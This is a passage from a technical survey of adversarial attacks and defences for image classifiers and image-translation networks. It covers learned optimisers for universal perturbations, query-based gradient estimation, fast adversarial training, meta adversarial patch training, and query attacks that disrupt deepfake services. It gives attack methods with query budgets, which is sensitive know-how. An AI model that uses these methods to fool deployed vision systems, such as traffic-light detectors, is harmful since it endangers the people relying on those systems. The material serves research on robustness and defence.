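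### An update rule for a single pixel value

The remedy comes from work on training neural networks. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced hand-written update rules with a small recurrent network, which reads the gradient at each step and outputs the change to make. A recurrent network also keeps a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next. Zhao et al. apply the same idea to a perturbation:

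Δθₖ, hₖ = R( g(θₖ₋₁), hₖ₋₁ )

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − Δθₖ

Here R is the recurrent network, g is the gradient of f on the seen images, and h is the hidden state. The starting perturbation θ₀ is random.

R updates each pixel value separately, taking that value's entry of the gradient as input and outputting the change to the value. All the values share the same weights, but each has its own hidden state. There are therefore 784 copies of R for an MNIST perturbation and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 perturbation, with the same weights in both cases.

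Zhao et al. use a long short-term memory network, a common type of recurrent network, with one layer of 10 hidden units. If its only input is the gradient entry, it has about 500 weights, compared with the 3,072 numbers in a learned start for CIFAR-10.

The hidden state lets R treat two values differently even when their current gradients are equal. Suppose both gradients are now 0.1, but one has been 0.1 at each of the last four steps and the other has alternated between 0.1 and −0.1. A gradient-sign step moves both values by the same amount, whereas R can learn to move the first one far and the second one hardly at all. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to momentum.

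However, R can't store a picture, because it has no information about where in the image its value lies or about the neighbouring values. Everything specific to the images and the network has to reach it through the gradient, step by step. A learned start, by contrast, contains a complete pattern but no information on how to change it.

#### Learning the rule

The learning procedure is:

```
repeat:
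    for each task in a random batch of tasks:
        θ₀ ← random pattern
        apply R for K steps, using gradients on the seen images
        loss ← weighted sum of f(θₖ) on the unseen images, k = 1 … K
    adjust the weights of R to lower the total loss of the batch
```

The loss covers every step because Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a loss on the final step alone gives too little information to train the rule efficiently. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the program backpropagates through 20 at a time.

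Most earlier learned optimisers measured the outer loss on the same images that the rule reads. Zhao et al. use this version as a baseline, and add the unseen images to its seen set so that both versions learn from the same data. They also bound the difference between the two outer gradients. It is at most

√2 · G · σ · √( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the smallest numbers of seen and unseen images in a task, G limits the size of the gradients, and σ measures how much the gradient varies between images. With four images of each kind the bound equals Gσ, and with 500 of each it is about 0.09 Gσ. The bound permits a large difference when images are few but doesn't prove that one exists, so the case for the unseen-image loss rests on the experiments.

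### Gradients from function values

The experiments assume an attacker who can send images to the network but can't read its weights. The rule then needs an estimate of the gradient, which Zhao et al. compute from changes in f:

g ≈ (1 / μn) Σⱼ [ f(θ + μuⱼ) − f(θ) ] uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random direction with normally distributed entries, n is the number of directions, and μ is a small step. A direction's weight in the sum is positive if moving along it raises f and negative if it lowers f. Suppose f is linear with gradient (3, 2). Moving by μ along (1, −1) raises f by μ, which contributes (1, −1). Moving by μ along (1, 1) raises f by 5μ, which contributes (5, 5). The two contributions average to (3, 2), the exact gradient.

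Real estimates are much rougher, because n is far smaller than the number of pixel values. In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019) had already trained a recurrent network of the same size on such estimates, for attacks on individual images. They used 20 directions for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. An estimate from 20 directions is a combination of those 20 vectors, so it misses most of a gradient with 784 entries. They argue that an update rule with a memory can average out some of this noise. On both data sets, their learned rule reached a lower loss in fewer steps than hand-designed methods with tuned step sizes.

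Each estimate needs n + 1 evaluations of f, and each evaluation queries the network on every seen image. With four images and the numbers of directions that Ruan and colleagues used, one step takes 84 queries on MNIST and 204 on CIFAR-10. The attack also needs the network's scores, since its loss can't be computed from labels alone.

Learning the rule through queries is harder, because the outer loss requires accurate gradients with respect to θ. Ruan and colleagues suggest computing them directly if the attacker owns the networks used for learning. Otherwise, the attacker can measure the gradient one pixel value at a time with two queries each, or 6,144 queries per CIFAR-10 gradient.

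### Results on 100 small tasks

Zhao et al. tested on 100 tasks. Each had two randomly chosen classes, with two seen and two unseen images per class. The attack success rate is the share of unseen images that the network mislabels. To train the optimiser, they generated 1,000 separate tasks from each image source.

The attacks targeted versions of LeNet, a small digit classifier from the 1990s, and VGG-11, a larger network from 2014. In the paper's text, the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet has more layers than the MNIST version, but the table lists both as LeNet-5.

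In the first experiment, all training was on MNIST. The table shows percentage success rates on unseen images after up to 200 steps.

| Method | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50 ± 7 | 25 ± 0 | 25 ± 0 |
| Singular vectors of a hidden layer | 63 ± 5 | 42 ± 4 | 38 ± 4 |
| Learned start (MAML) | 100 ± 0 | – | – |
| Learned rule, outer loss on seen images | 100 ± 0 | 40 ± 10 | 36 ± 2 |
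| Learned rule, outer loss on unseen images | 100 ± 0 | 50 ± 0 | 48 ± 3 |

All three learned methods fooled the network on every unseen MNIST image, so the MNIST results don't rank them. On CIFAR-10, a rule trained only on digits still had twice the success rate of PGD and beat the singular-vector method of Khrulkov and Oseledets by 8 to 10 points. The version with the outer loss measured on seen images did slightly worse than the singular-vector method, which takes no repeated steps. The learned rule's advantage over that method therefore depends entirely on measuring the outer loss on unseen images.

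The error figures are hard to interpret. The score on a task with four unseen images can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If ± were the spread across tasks, PGD would have fooled exactly one CIFAR-10 image in every task, which is implausible. The numbers may be medians. A gap of 8 points on such coarse scores is weak evidence.

A rate of exactly 50% could also have a mundane cause. Universal perturbations often push images towards a few dominant labels. If a perturbation moved every image in a two-class task to one of those classes, it would fail on the half that already belong to that class and succeed on the other half.

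#### Learning from both sources

In the second experiment, the methods learned from MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks together, except MAML, which learned a separate starting point for each dataset. The table gives the success rate within 100 steps, the perturbation size at 100 steps, and the number of steps needed to first reach 100% success.

| Test tasks | Method | Success within 100 steps | Size (ℓ₁) | Steps to 100% |
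|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Learned starts | 75% | 0.117 | 137 |
| MNIST | Rule, seen-image loss | 77% | 0.112 | 125 |
| MNIST | Rule, unseen-image loss | 100% | 0.101 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned starts | 96% | 0.071 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rule, seen-image loss | 95% | 0.069 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rule, unseen-image loss | 100% | 0.063 | 55 |
| Both | Learned starts | 95% | 0.099 | 103 |
| Both | Rule, seen-image loss | 92% | 0.096 | 93 |
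| Both | Rule, unseen-image loss | 100% | 0.089 | 68 |

The rule with the unseen-image loss was fastest everywhere, and its perturbations were the smallest. It needed 33% to 38% fewer steps than the learned starts. Most of that advantage comes from the choice of outer loss, since the rule trained on seen images was only 9% to 18% faster than the learned starts.

The source of the training tasks made a bigger difference than the method. On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, the best rule's success rose from 50% to 100% when its training included CIFAR-10 tasks, and the weaker rule's rose from 40% to 95%. A single rule can thus handle several image sizes, but it works well only on sources like those it was trained on. Similarly, Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that their optimiser still worked on networks with more or wider layers than the one it was trained on, but failed when they changed the activation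 function.

#### How large the perturbations are

The paper gives no scale for the ℓ₁ sizes. A total change of 0.063 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would be about 0.005 levels per value, and rounding to whole levels would erase it. The figure is more likely an average change per value on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be about 16 levels, twice the largest change that the usual budget of 8/255 allows for any value. These success rates therefore can't be compared with results at 8/255. The comparison within the table is fairer, since all the methods minimised the same penalised objective.

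### How few the few images are

The attacker adapts to four images, but its training uses a thousand tasks with eight images each, or 8,000 draws from a source. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each and therefore only 45 different pairs, so each pair appears in about 22 training tasks on average. A test task from the same source has new images, but its pair of classes probably appeared in training, and its network certainly did.

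An attacker with that much data could pool the images and compute one ordinary universal perturbation, without adaptation. The mini-batch method of Shafahi and colleagues needed only 5,000 images to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network on most test images. Zhao et al. don't include such a baseline. Their PGD uses only the four images of the current task, so its 25% doesn't show what the pooled data could have achieved. The baseline would be unavailable when the source and the network are both new, as in the first experiment, where the learned rule reached 50%.

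The offline computation is large too. With the numbers of directions from Ruan and colleagues, running 200 steps once on each of 1,000 MNIST tasks takes 16.8 million queries, not counting the outer gradients. An attacker can run these on their own network and would query the real target only during adaptation. Reaching 100% success on a new CIFAR-10 task after 55 steps would still take about 11,000 queries. The attacker can then reuse the perturbation on new images of those two classes without further queries.

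The number of training tasks may also affect the comparison with MAML. On MNIST a start has 784 numbers to learn, while the rule has about 500 weights, each trained on all the pixels at once. The rule may therefore need fewer tasks, and its lead on MNIST (92 steps against 137) could shrink for an attacker with many more than 1,000 tasks from one source.

### A learned start or a learned rule

The comparison is between a learned start with plain gradient descent and a random start with a learned rule. Zhao et al. don't report a learned start with a learned rule, which would show whether the two gains add up, at least for a single image size.

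Their figures also concern attacks of 55 steps or more, so they are weak evidence about one-step attacks. At the first step no pixel value has a history, so if the hidden states start out equal, R applies the same function to every gradient entry. It can set how far each value moves, but it has no learned pattern to use where the gradient is misleading. With a single adaptation step, only the learned start, not R, can supply a joint movement of many pixels.

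With a few more steps, a learned rule may help early on. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) ran a recurrent attack on individual images for ten steps with exact gradients. Its loss stayed above that of the hand-designed attacks throughout, and the gap was widest in the first few steps. Step size may explain the early gap, since PGD with small fixed steps needs several of them to cross the budget, while a learned rule can start with larger ones.

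A learned rule helps very little against networks trained to resist attacks when the gradients are exact. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent optimiser for image-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Twenty steps of it lowered the accuracy of four robust networks by only 0.14 to 0.16 points more than twenty steps of PGD. Their training penalises updates that differ from PGD's sign step, which made learning faster but may also limit how much the rule can improve on PGD. A learned rule has much more to correct in the experiments of Zhao et al., where the gradient estimates are noisy.

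Yang and colleagues also tested better starting points in attacks with 100 steps and 20 restarts on twelve robust networks. They replaced PGD's random starts with a hand-designed method that spreads the starting points by their effect on the network's output, which lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.4 points. Adding the learned rule to those starts lowered it by another 0.05 to 0.18 points. On every network, changing the starts lowered accuracy by at least three times as much as changing the rule. These starts were computed separately for each image, so the result supports using good starting points in general but doesn't show that a shared one would do as well.

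## Shared starting perturbations in adversarial training

The learned starts described so far were for attacks on a fully trained network. Adversarial training attacks a network whose weights change after every batch, so a good start can become less effective. But it also uses each image a hundred times or more and computes a gradient each time, so it can learn a start with almost no extra computation.

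The training problem has two levels:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max L(x + δ, y; w) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here w stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation looks for the worst perturbation of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training runs an attack instead. With ten-step PGD, each image takes eleven gradient evaluations, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. With a one-step attack, it takes two. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 passes over the data took 265 minutes with ten-step PGD and 51 minutes with one step from a random start, close to the expected ratio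 of 11 to 2.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can fail in a way researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a single pass through the training data, a network can lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD while its accuracy under the training attack rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a ResNet-18.

A one-step attack tests the network at only one point per image, the corner of the budget that the gradient at the start points to. Training can lower the loss on the attacked images by making the network classify the whole region within the budget correctly, or by distorting the loss surface near the start so that the gradient points to a harmless corner. In the second case, the attack no longer produces difficult images, and the network in effect trains on clean ones.

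Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0. In finer measurements, the cosine started to fall 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy did.

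The training loss did not reveal the collapse. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed state, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD dropped by about 70%. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to move the weights back. A short attack can also miss the collapse. Under three-step PGD with small steps, accuracy rose to 86% on a network that ten-step PGD broke, so anyone who monitors training with a fast attack needs a stronger one as a check.

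Other researchers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. These accounts may well be compatible, because they describe different symptoms of the same event.

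The starting perturbation determines where the attack computes the gradient. With a zero start, the attack always computes it at the image itself, so the loss surface only has to bend at one point per image for the attack to fail. Jia and colleagues found that the training attack's success rate dropped sharply at about epoch 20 with a zero start and at about epoch 74 with a random start, so random starts delay the collapse but don't prevent it. Two-step PGD, which amounts to FGSM started from the result of another FGSM step, didn't collapse in 110 epochs. But it needs an additional gradient evaluation per image, and Jia and colleagues wanted a start of similar quality without that computation.

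Another remedy is a small step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM with a step of only 4/255 doesn't collapse. *SORA* (2026) lists others, which use larger random noise, adapt the step size or add a penalty to the loss.

### Starts from earlier perturbations

Jia and colleagues reused perturbations that training had already computed. They tried three sources, which were the previous batch, the same image's perturbation from the previous pass, and a running sum of the same image's gradient signs over all earlier passes. The last version keeps a start η and a running sum m for every image:

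```
g ← sign of the loss gradient at x + η
δ ← clip( η + α · g, −ε, ε )           # perturbation for training now
m ← μ · m + g
η ← clip( η + α · sign(m), −ε, ε )     # start for the next pass
```

With μ = 0.3, recent passes count most. Jia and colleagues also added a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared distance between the network's outputs at x + η and x + δ. The collapse depends on sharp bending between those two points, which the penalty discourages. The penalty increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes.

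The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD.

| Start | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| Previous batch | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Previous pass | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Running sum of gradient signs | 44.0 | 49.0 |

A random start with the penalty did better than any start without it, so much of the method's final robustness doesn't come from the start. But without the penalty, all three reused starts prevented the collapse, whereas the random-start network finished training with 0% accuracy.

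The previous-batch result is the most relevant to shared perturbations. Training draws batches at random, so each image starts from a perturbation made for an unrelated image. The previous-batch start still did only 0.7 points worse than the best start when neither used the penalty. Evidently, a start doesn't need to fit its image closely to be useful in training. On ImageNet, storing a start for every image took too much memory, so Jia and colleagues used the previous-batch start there. At a budget of 8/255, the network had 14.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0% after training from a random start.

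### One start for many images

Pan et al. (2024) argue that the start stored for an individual image is a universal perturbation for that image and its augmented copies. Training usually augments images by randomly shifting and flipping them, so the network sees a slightly different version of each image on each pass. Shifting an image by one pixel also shifts its gradient, so the running sum that produces the start mixes gradients from many versions of the image.

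They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on the original images often fooled the network on those images but did so much less often on augmented copies. The stored starts worked about equally well on both, and better on the copies than the transferred FGSM and PGD perturbations did. The same was true for test images not used to train the network. This supports their interpretation, although "universal" here means effective across versions of one image, a much weaker property than working on most images.

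If a start already has to serve many versions of one image, similar images might as well share one. Pan et al. tried a single pattern for the whole data set, one per class, and one per group of images with similar features. With i as the index of the pattern assigned to image x, each training step is:

```
x̂ ← x + δᵢ
g ← sign of the loss gradient at x̂
x_adv ← x + ε · g
mᵢ ← μ · mᵢ + g
δᵢ ← clip( δᵢ + α · sign(mᵢ) )
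update w on  L(x_adv) + λ · ‖f(x_adv) − f(x̂)‖²
```

The shared pattern only determines the point where the attack computes the gradient. The training image x_adv contains none of the pattern itself, just as the step of size 2 in the earlier linear example completely replaced the start. This fits with another of their experiments, in which letting the patterns grow to 16/255, twice the budget, slightly improved accuracy under AutoAttack.

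The per-class version needs each image's label, which is always available during training. For the feature version, a second, small network takes the output of the classifier's penultimate layer and learns to predict the class, and its most active hidden unit determines which pattern is used. Pan et al. used 50 patterns for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and 300 for Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). Using 30 or 100 patterns on CIFAR-10 made little difference.

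#### Memory and time

The clearest benefit of sharing starting perturbations is lower memory use. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so storing one start per image at four bytes per value takes about 614 megabytes, and the running sums take the same amount again. One shared perturbation takes 12 kilobytes, and 50 take about 0.6 megabytes. For a million ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, individual starts would need roughly 600 gigabytes, while a few hundred shared perturbations would need less than one gigabyte.

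Sharing starting perturbations across images does not make training faster. Pan et al. used different hardware from earlier papers and report only ratios, but the single and per-class patterns need as much computation as a separate start for each image. Jia and colleagues timed training with separate starts at 73 minutes, about 3.6 times faster than PGD training. The feature version needs one more forward pass per image.

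### Whether sharing costs robustness

The next table compares percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The 2024 columns come from Pan et al. The 2026 columns come from Pan's paper, which takes its baselines from the released results of *FastAT Benchmark*, where every method was trained under the same protocol.

| Start or training method | CIFAR-10, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | CIFAR-100, 2024 | CIFAR-100, 2026 | Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 |
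|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1 | 43.1 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| One per image, from earlier passes | 49.0 | 49.9 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| One for all images | 48.7 | 49.4 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| One per class | 48.8 | 49.6 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 18.3 | 19.2 |
| One per feature group | 49.2 | 49.7 | 26.6 | 26.0 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| PGD training | 48.7 | 44.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
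| PGD training, averaged weights | – | 50.5 | – | 26.9 | – | 19.8 |

In the 2024 results, the feature version did best on all three data sets. Its largest lead over individual starts was one point, on Tiny ImageNet. In the 2026 results, individual starts beat every kind of shared start on every data set, by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

The 2026 comparison is probably fairer. Pan et al. kept a running average of the weights in their own runs, which often makes a network more robust. But their Tiny ImageNet figures for individual starts are identical to those that Jia and colleagues published, probably for networks trained without averaging. Averaging improved PGD training on that data set by almost three points in the 2026 results, so it could easily explain the shared starts' lead in 2024.

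A single pattern for all images thus comes within about half a point of one pattern per image while using a small fraction of the memory. Both are much better than a plain random start. Under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the 2024 network trained with one shared pattern had 56.1% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for the PGD-trained one, but under AutoAttack the two were level. With averaged weights, PGD training beat every shared and individual start in the 2026 table.

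#### A generator that learns each start

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, replaced stored starts with a small generator, a neural network of three layers. For each image x, training computes the gradient sign s at the clean image, and the generator turns both into a start:

η = ε · G(x, s)

One FGSM step from x + η then gives the training perturbation. The classifier's updates lower the loss on the perturbed images, and every twentieth batch the generator is updated to raise that loss. The generator thus adapts as the classifier's weights change, and it needs no memory for individual images. The method needs a second gradient evaluation per image, and training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 83 minutes.

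The classifier reached 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 47.9% at the end of training. Ten-step PGD training reached 48.7% in 265 minutes. Two-step PGD, which also uses two attack gradients per image, took 77 minutes but reached only 44.5%. The generator's output was therefore a better starting point than a plain FGSM step.

Most of the useful information came from the gradient. With only the gradient sign as input, the generator gave 44.3%. With only the image, training collapsed and the final network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using a different starting perturbation for each image can therefore still fail to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

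The 2026 table doesn't include the generator, so comparing it with shared starts means using results from different papers. Its 48.5% is slightly below the 48.7% to 49.2% that Pan et al. report for shared starts with the same architecture, number of passes and budget, but the shared-start runs also used averaged weights and the penalty. The baseline with a random start scored 37.1% in one paper and 46.1% in the other, so a gap of half a point means very little. There is no good evidence that the generator's individual starts beat a single shared pattern, and they take somewhat longer to compute.

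Pan's own method, also from 2026, suggests that the choice of start matters less. It uses a fresh random start for every batch, adds two penalties that keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. It reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny ImageNet, the best results of any fast method in the table. Without the reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest methods that need only two passes per image.

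### A pool of universal patches that follows the model

The methods above use a shared pattern to train networks against image-specific attacks. *Meta Adversarial Training* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) instead aims to make networks resist universal attacks. It focuses mainly on universal patches, small areas of the image that the attacker can fill with any pixel values, like a printed sticker in front of a camera.

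The strongest universal patch depends on the weights, and computing a new one for every batch would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues had kept a single universal perturbation and updated it with one step per batch. Metzen and colleagues keep a pool of patches. In simplified form, training does the following for each image:

```
draw F patches from the pool and keep Ξ, the one with the highest loss
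ξ ← K gradient-sign steps on this image, starting from Ξ
update the weights on the image with ξ applied
Ξ ← (1 − σ) · Ξ + σ · ξ
```

The last line is the first-order Reptile update, which moves the stored patch towards the adapted one, a quarter of the way when σ = 0.25. The weights change little from one batch to the next, so a few steps are enough to turn the stored patch into a strong attack on the current network. With K = 1, σ = 1 and a single patch, the loop reduces to the method of Shafahi and colleagues.

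Each patch in the pool also has its own randomly assigned step size and its own target class, the wrong class towards which the steps push the network. The fixed targets prevent the patches from all exploiting the same weakness. The method requires the same computation as adversarial training with K-step PGD, plus F forward passes to choose the patch.

Yuan and colleagues computed their meta perturbations with adaptation steps on whole batches. Here each image gets its own steps, so the inner step matches how training uses the patch. After training, the network is attacked with universal patches that are not adapted to individual images, which are easier to resist than the attacks used in training.

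#### Results on photographs

Metzen and colleagues first tested patches of 24 by 24 pixels, which cover 14% of a Tiny ImageNet image. They attacked each network with 2,500-step optimisations, using many combinations of step size and momentum. Some attacks started from random patches, some started from pieces of real images, some used only coarse patterns, and some reused patches from earlier in training. The pool held 1,000 patches, with K = F = 5.

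| Training | Clean images | Attack from random patches | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Adversarial, one patch per image | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| Shafahi and colleagues' method | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 53% |

The network in the third row was trained against one slowly changing patch. It looked fairly robust until the attack started from a piece of an image, and then it had almost no protection left. Metzen and colleagues suspect that earlier work overestimated robustness for this reason.

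The choice of starting patches was the most important part of the design. When the pool began with random patches instead of pieces of images, accuracy under the strongest attack dropped from 53% to 23%. Accuracy was 45% with only one adaptation step and 50% with σ = 1, which replaces the stored patch completely. The meta-learning helps, but the variety in the pool and its starting images seem to help more.

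#### Traffic lights

The second test used a traffic light detector trained on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights data set. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in images of 1280 by 704, or 0.45% of the area, and never covered a real light during training. The pool held only ten patches, because the data set has four classes, and each patch received three adaptation steps per image.

Metzen and colleagues measured recall, the share of real lights that the detector finds, and mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that also falls when the detector reports lights that don't exist. All the detectors scored 0.41 in mean average precision on clean images. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary detector fell to 0.09, the one trained with Shafahi and colleagues' method to 0.26, and the best version of meta adversarial training only to 0.38. That version started its pool from pieces of training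 images. With random patches and one adaptation step, meta adversarial training scored about the same as Shafahi and colleagues' method.

Patches made the ordinary detector miss real lights, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car, and its recall fell to 0.37. Both defences kept recall between about 0.42 and 0.45, so missed lights were not much of a problem with either. The defences differed in their false detections. Attack patches against the defended detectors often came to look like traffic lights, and the detector with the weaker defence identified them as real.

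Metzen and colleagues inserted these patches digitally, which they argue is the harder test because a printed patch also has to work under changing light, distance and angle. A digital test of one patch size still doesn't show how the detector would handle a larger sticker or one that covers part of a traffic light.

### What robustness to universal perturbations costs

Training against one universal perturbation takes little compute. Shafahi and colleagues update the weights on a batch and then take one gradient-sign step on the shared perturbation, which takes twice as long as ordinary training. Their faster version gets both updates from the same backward pass and adds almost no time to ordinary training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

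| Training | Clean images | Under a universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| FGSM on each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Seven-step PGD on each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| One universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One universal perturbation, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Training against universal perturbations lowered clean accuracy by less than two points here, compared with eight for PGD training. The drop was larger on ImageNet with a budget of 10/255, where an AlexNet's clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5% while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack and was no more accurate on clean images.

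Training against a universal perturbation also gives limited protection against image-specific attacks. Under image-specific PGD with 20 steps, the CIFAR-10 network trained this way had only 17.2% accuracy, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8%. Shafahi and colleagues found the result interesting because the training never included image-specific perturbations, but an attacker who can compute a perturbation for each image would still fool the network most of the time.

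Stronger universal attacks also reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Metzen and colleagues tested perturbations of up to 20/255 on Tiny ImageNet. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 17% for the network trained with Shafahi and colleagues' method, 21% for one trained with image-specific PGD, and 39% for one trained with meta adversarial training. All three were seven to nine points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. In the patch experiment, only Shafahi and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy, and meta adversarial training raised it by four points. A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so training against a varied pool of patches may work like ordinary data augmentation.

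Training from scratch isn't always possible, for example when a company uses a network that someone else trained. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repair a trained network with a small set of clean images, at most 5% of the training set. They found that images with a universal perturbation produce activations with much lower entropy in the deep layers than clean images do. Entropy is low when a few neurons dominate, as if the perturbation's features had overwhelmed those of the image. The repair doesn't require computing a universal perturbation. It changes clean images by gradient steps so that they produce low entropy, and then fine-tunes the network to classify them correctly.

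Averaged over seven networks, Sun and colleagues' repair reduced the success of targeted universal attacks from 79.4% to 2.8% and increased accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%. It took 19 minutes and lowered clean accuracy by two points. Fine-tuning on targeted adversarial images for the same number of attack steps left a success rate of 16.7% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, gave higher accuracy under attack (81.6%) but lowered clean accuracy by eleven points.

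A network can also misclassify many perturbed images even if it rarely outputs the attacker's target class. After the repair, the ImageNet network VGG19 assigned that class to only 7.7% of perturbed images, but it classified just 43.1% of them correctly, compared with about 66% of clean images.

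## Adapting a shared perturbation without access to gradients

A company that trains or repairs its own network can compute the gradients it needs, but someone protecting a photograph from an online deepfake service can't, because the service only takes a picture and returns an altered one. The protector has to work out each step of adapting the perturbation from the service's outputs, and one output carries much less information than a gradient.

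*Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations* (2020) adapted standard query attacks on classifiers to this problem and found that they needed too many queries to be practical. It therefore attacked a small set of photographs first and reused the results on the rest. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2023) developed the method further in *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks* and tested it on two networks.

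Both networks take a photograph of a face and return an edited version. GANimation changes the expression, and StarGAN changes attributes such as hair colour or apparent age. Because the output is a picture rather than a class, the loss is a distance between two pictures. The attack on GANimation aimed to neutralise the edit by bringing the output within 0.005 of the original photograph, so that the added smile didn't appear. The attack on StarGAN aimed to ruin the edit by moving the output at least 0.05 away from what the network would otherwise have produced. The perturbation had no per-pixel limit, and the paper reports its Euclidean length.

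### Learning directions, then searching along them

In the first phase, which Ruiz and colleagues call leaking, an ordinary query attack perturbs a small set of images. For GANimation they used 100 random photographs for each of three expressions, which gave 300 perturbations. For StarGAN they used ten photographs with five attributes, which gave 50. The attack estimated gradients from random directions, much as Zhao et al. did inside their learned optimiser.

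Principal component analysis then turns these perturbations into a list of directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the variation among the perturbations each one explains. Kamath and colleagues had kept only the top singular vector and used it as one universal perturbation. Here the protector keeps many components and builds a different combination for each image:

δ = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + a₃q₃ + …

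The images share the directions q, and the search finds the amounts a. It begins at the unaltered photograph, so what the method learns in advance is where to look, not a starting pattern. The second phase, exploitation, runs as follows:

```
for each new image x:
    δ ← 0
    until the output meets the goal or the queries run out:
        q ← next component
        if δ + α · q improves the loss:        δ ← δ + α · q
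        else if δ − α · q improves the loss:   δ ← δ − α · q
        after 20 rounds without improvement, switch to a full set of directions
```

This is the existing search method SimBA with learned directions. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA with generic directions, such as single pixel values. Each round takes one query if the positive step helps and two if it doesn't, with a measured average of 1.4 to 1.5. The switch at the end is necessary because a few hundred components can't express every perturbation of, for example, a 128 by 128 colour image, which has 49,152 values.

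### Amortised queries per image

The table gives the mean number of queries per image, the mean perturbation length and the success rate, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Search method | GANimation queries | Length | Success | StarGAN queries | Length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates (NES) | 598 | 1.82 | 98.8% | 1,001 | 2.90 | 99.8% |
| Square Attack | 531 | 5.00 | 98.8% | 3,856 | 5.00 | 98.7% |
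| SimBA, generic directions | 551 | 4.87 | 97.9% | 444 | 5.93 | 100% |
| SimBA, learned components | 231 | 2.42 | 98.8% | 136 | 4.88 | 100% |

Adding the learned components to the search cut queries by 58% on GANimation and 69% on StarGAN. It also halved the length of the perturbations on GANimation and shortened them by 18% on StarGAN. Gradient estimation still found the shortest perturbations on both networks, but needed many more queries.

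These query counts leave out the leaking phase. Amortised queries per image spread that offline cost C over all N images that later benefit from it:

amortised queries = q + C / N

Here q is the mean number of queries in the exploitation phase. The leaking phase averaged 351.9 queries per image on GANimation and 928.4 on StarGAN. If those averages are per perturbation, C is about 105,600 for GANimation and 46,400 for StarGAN.

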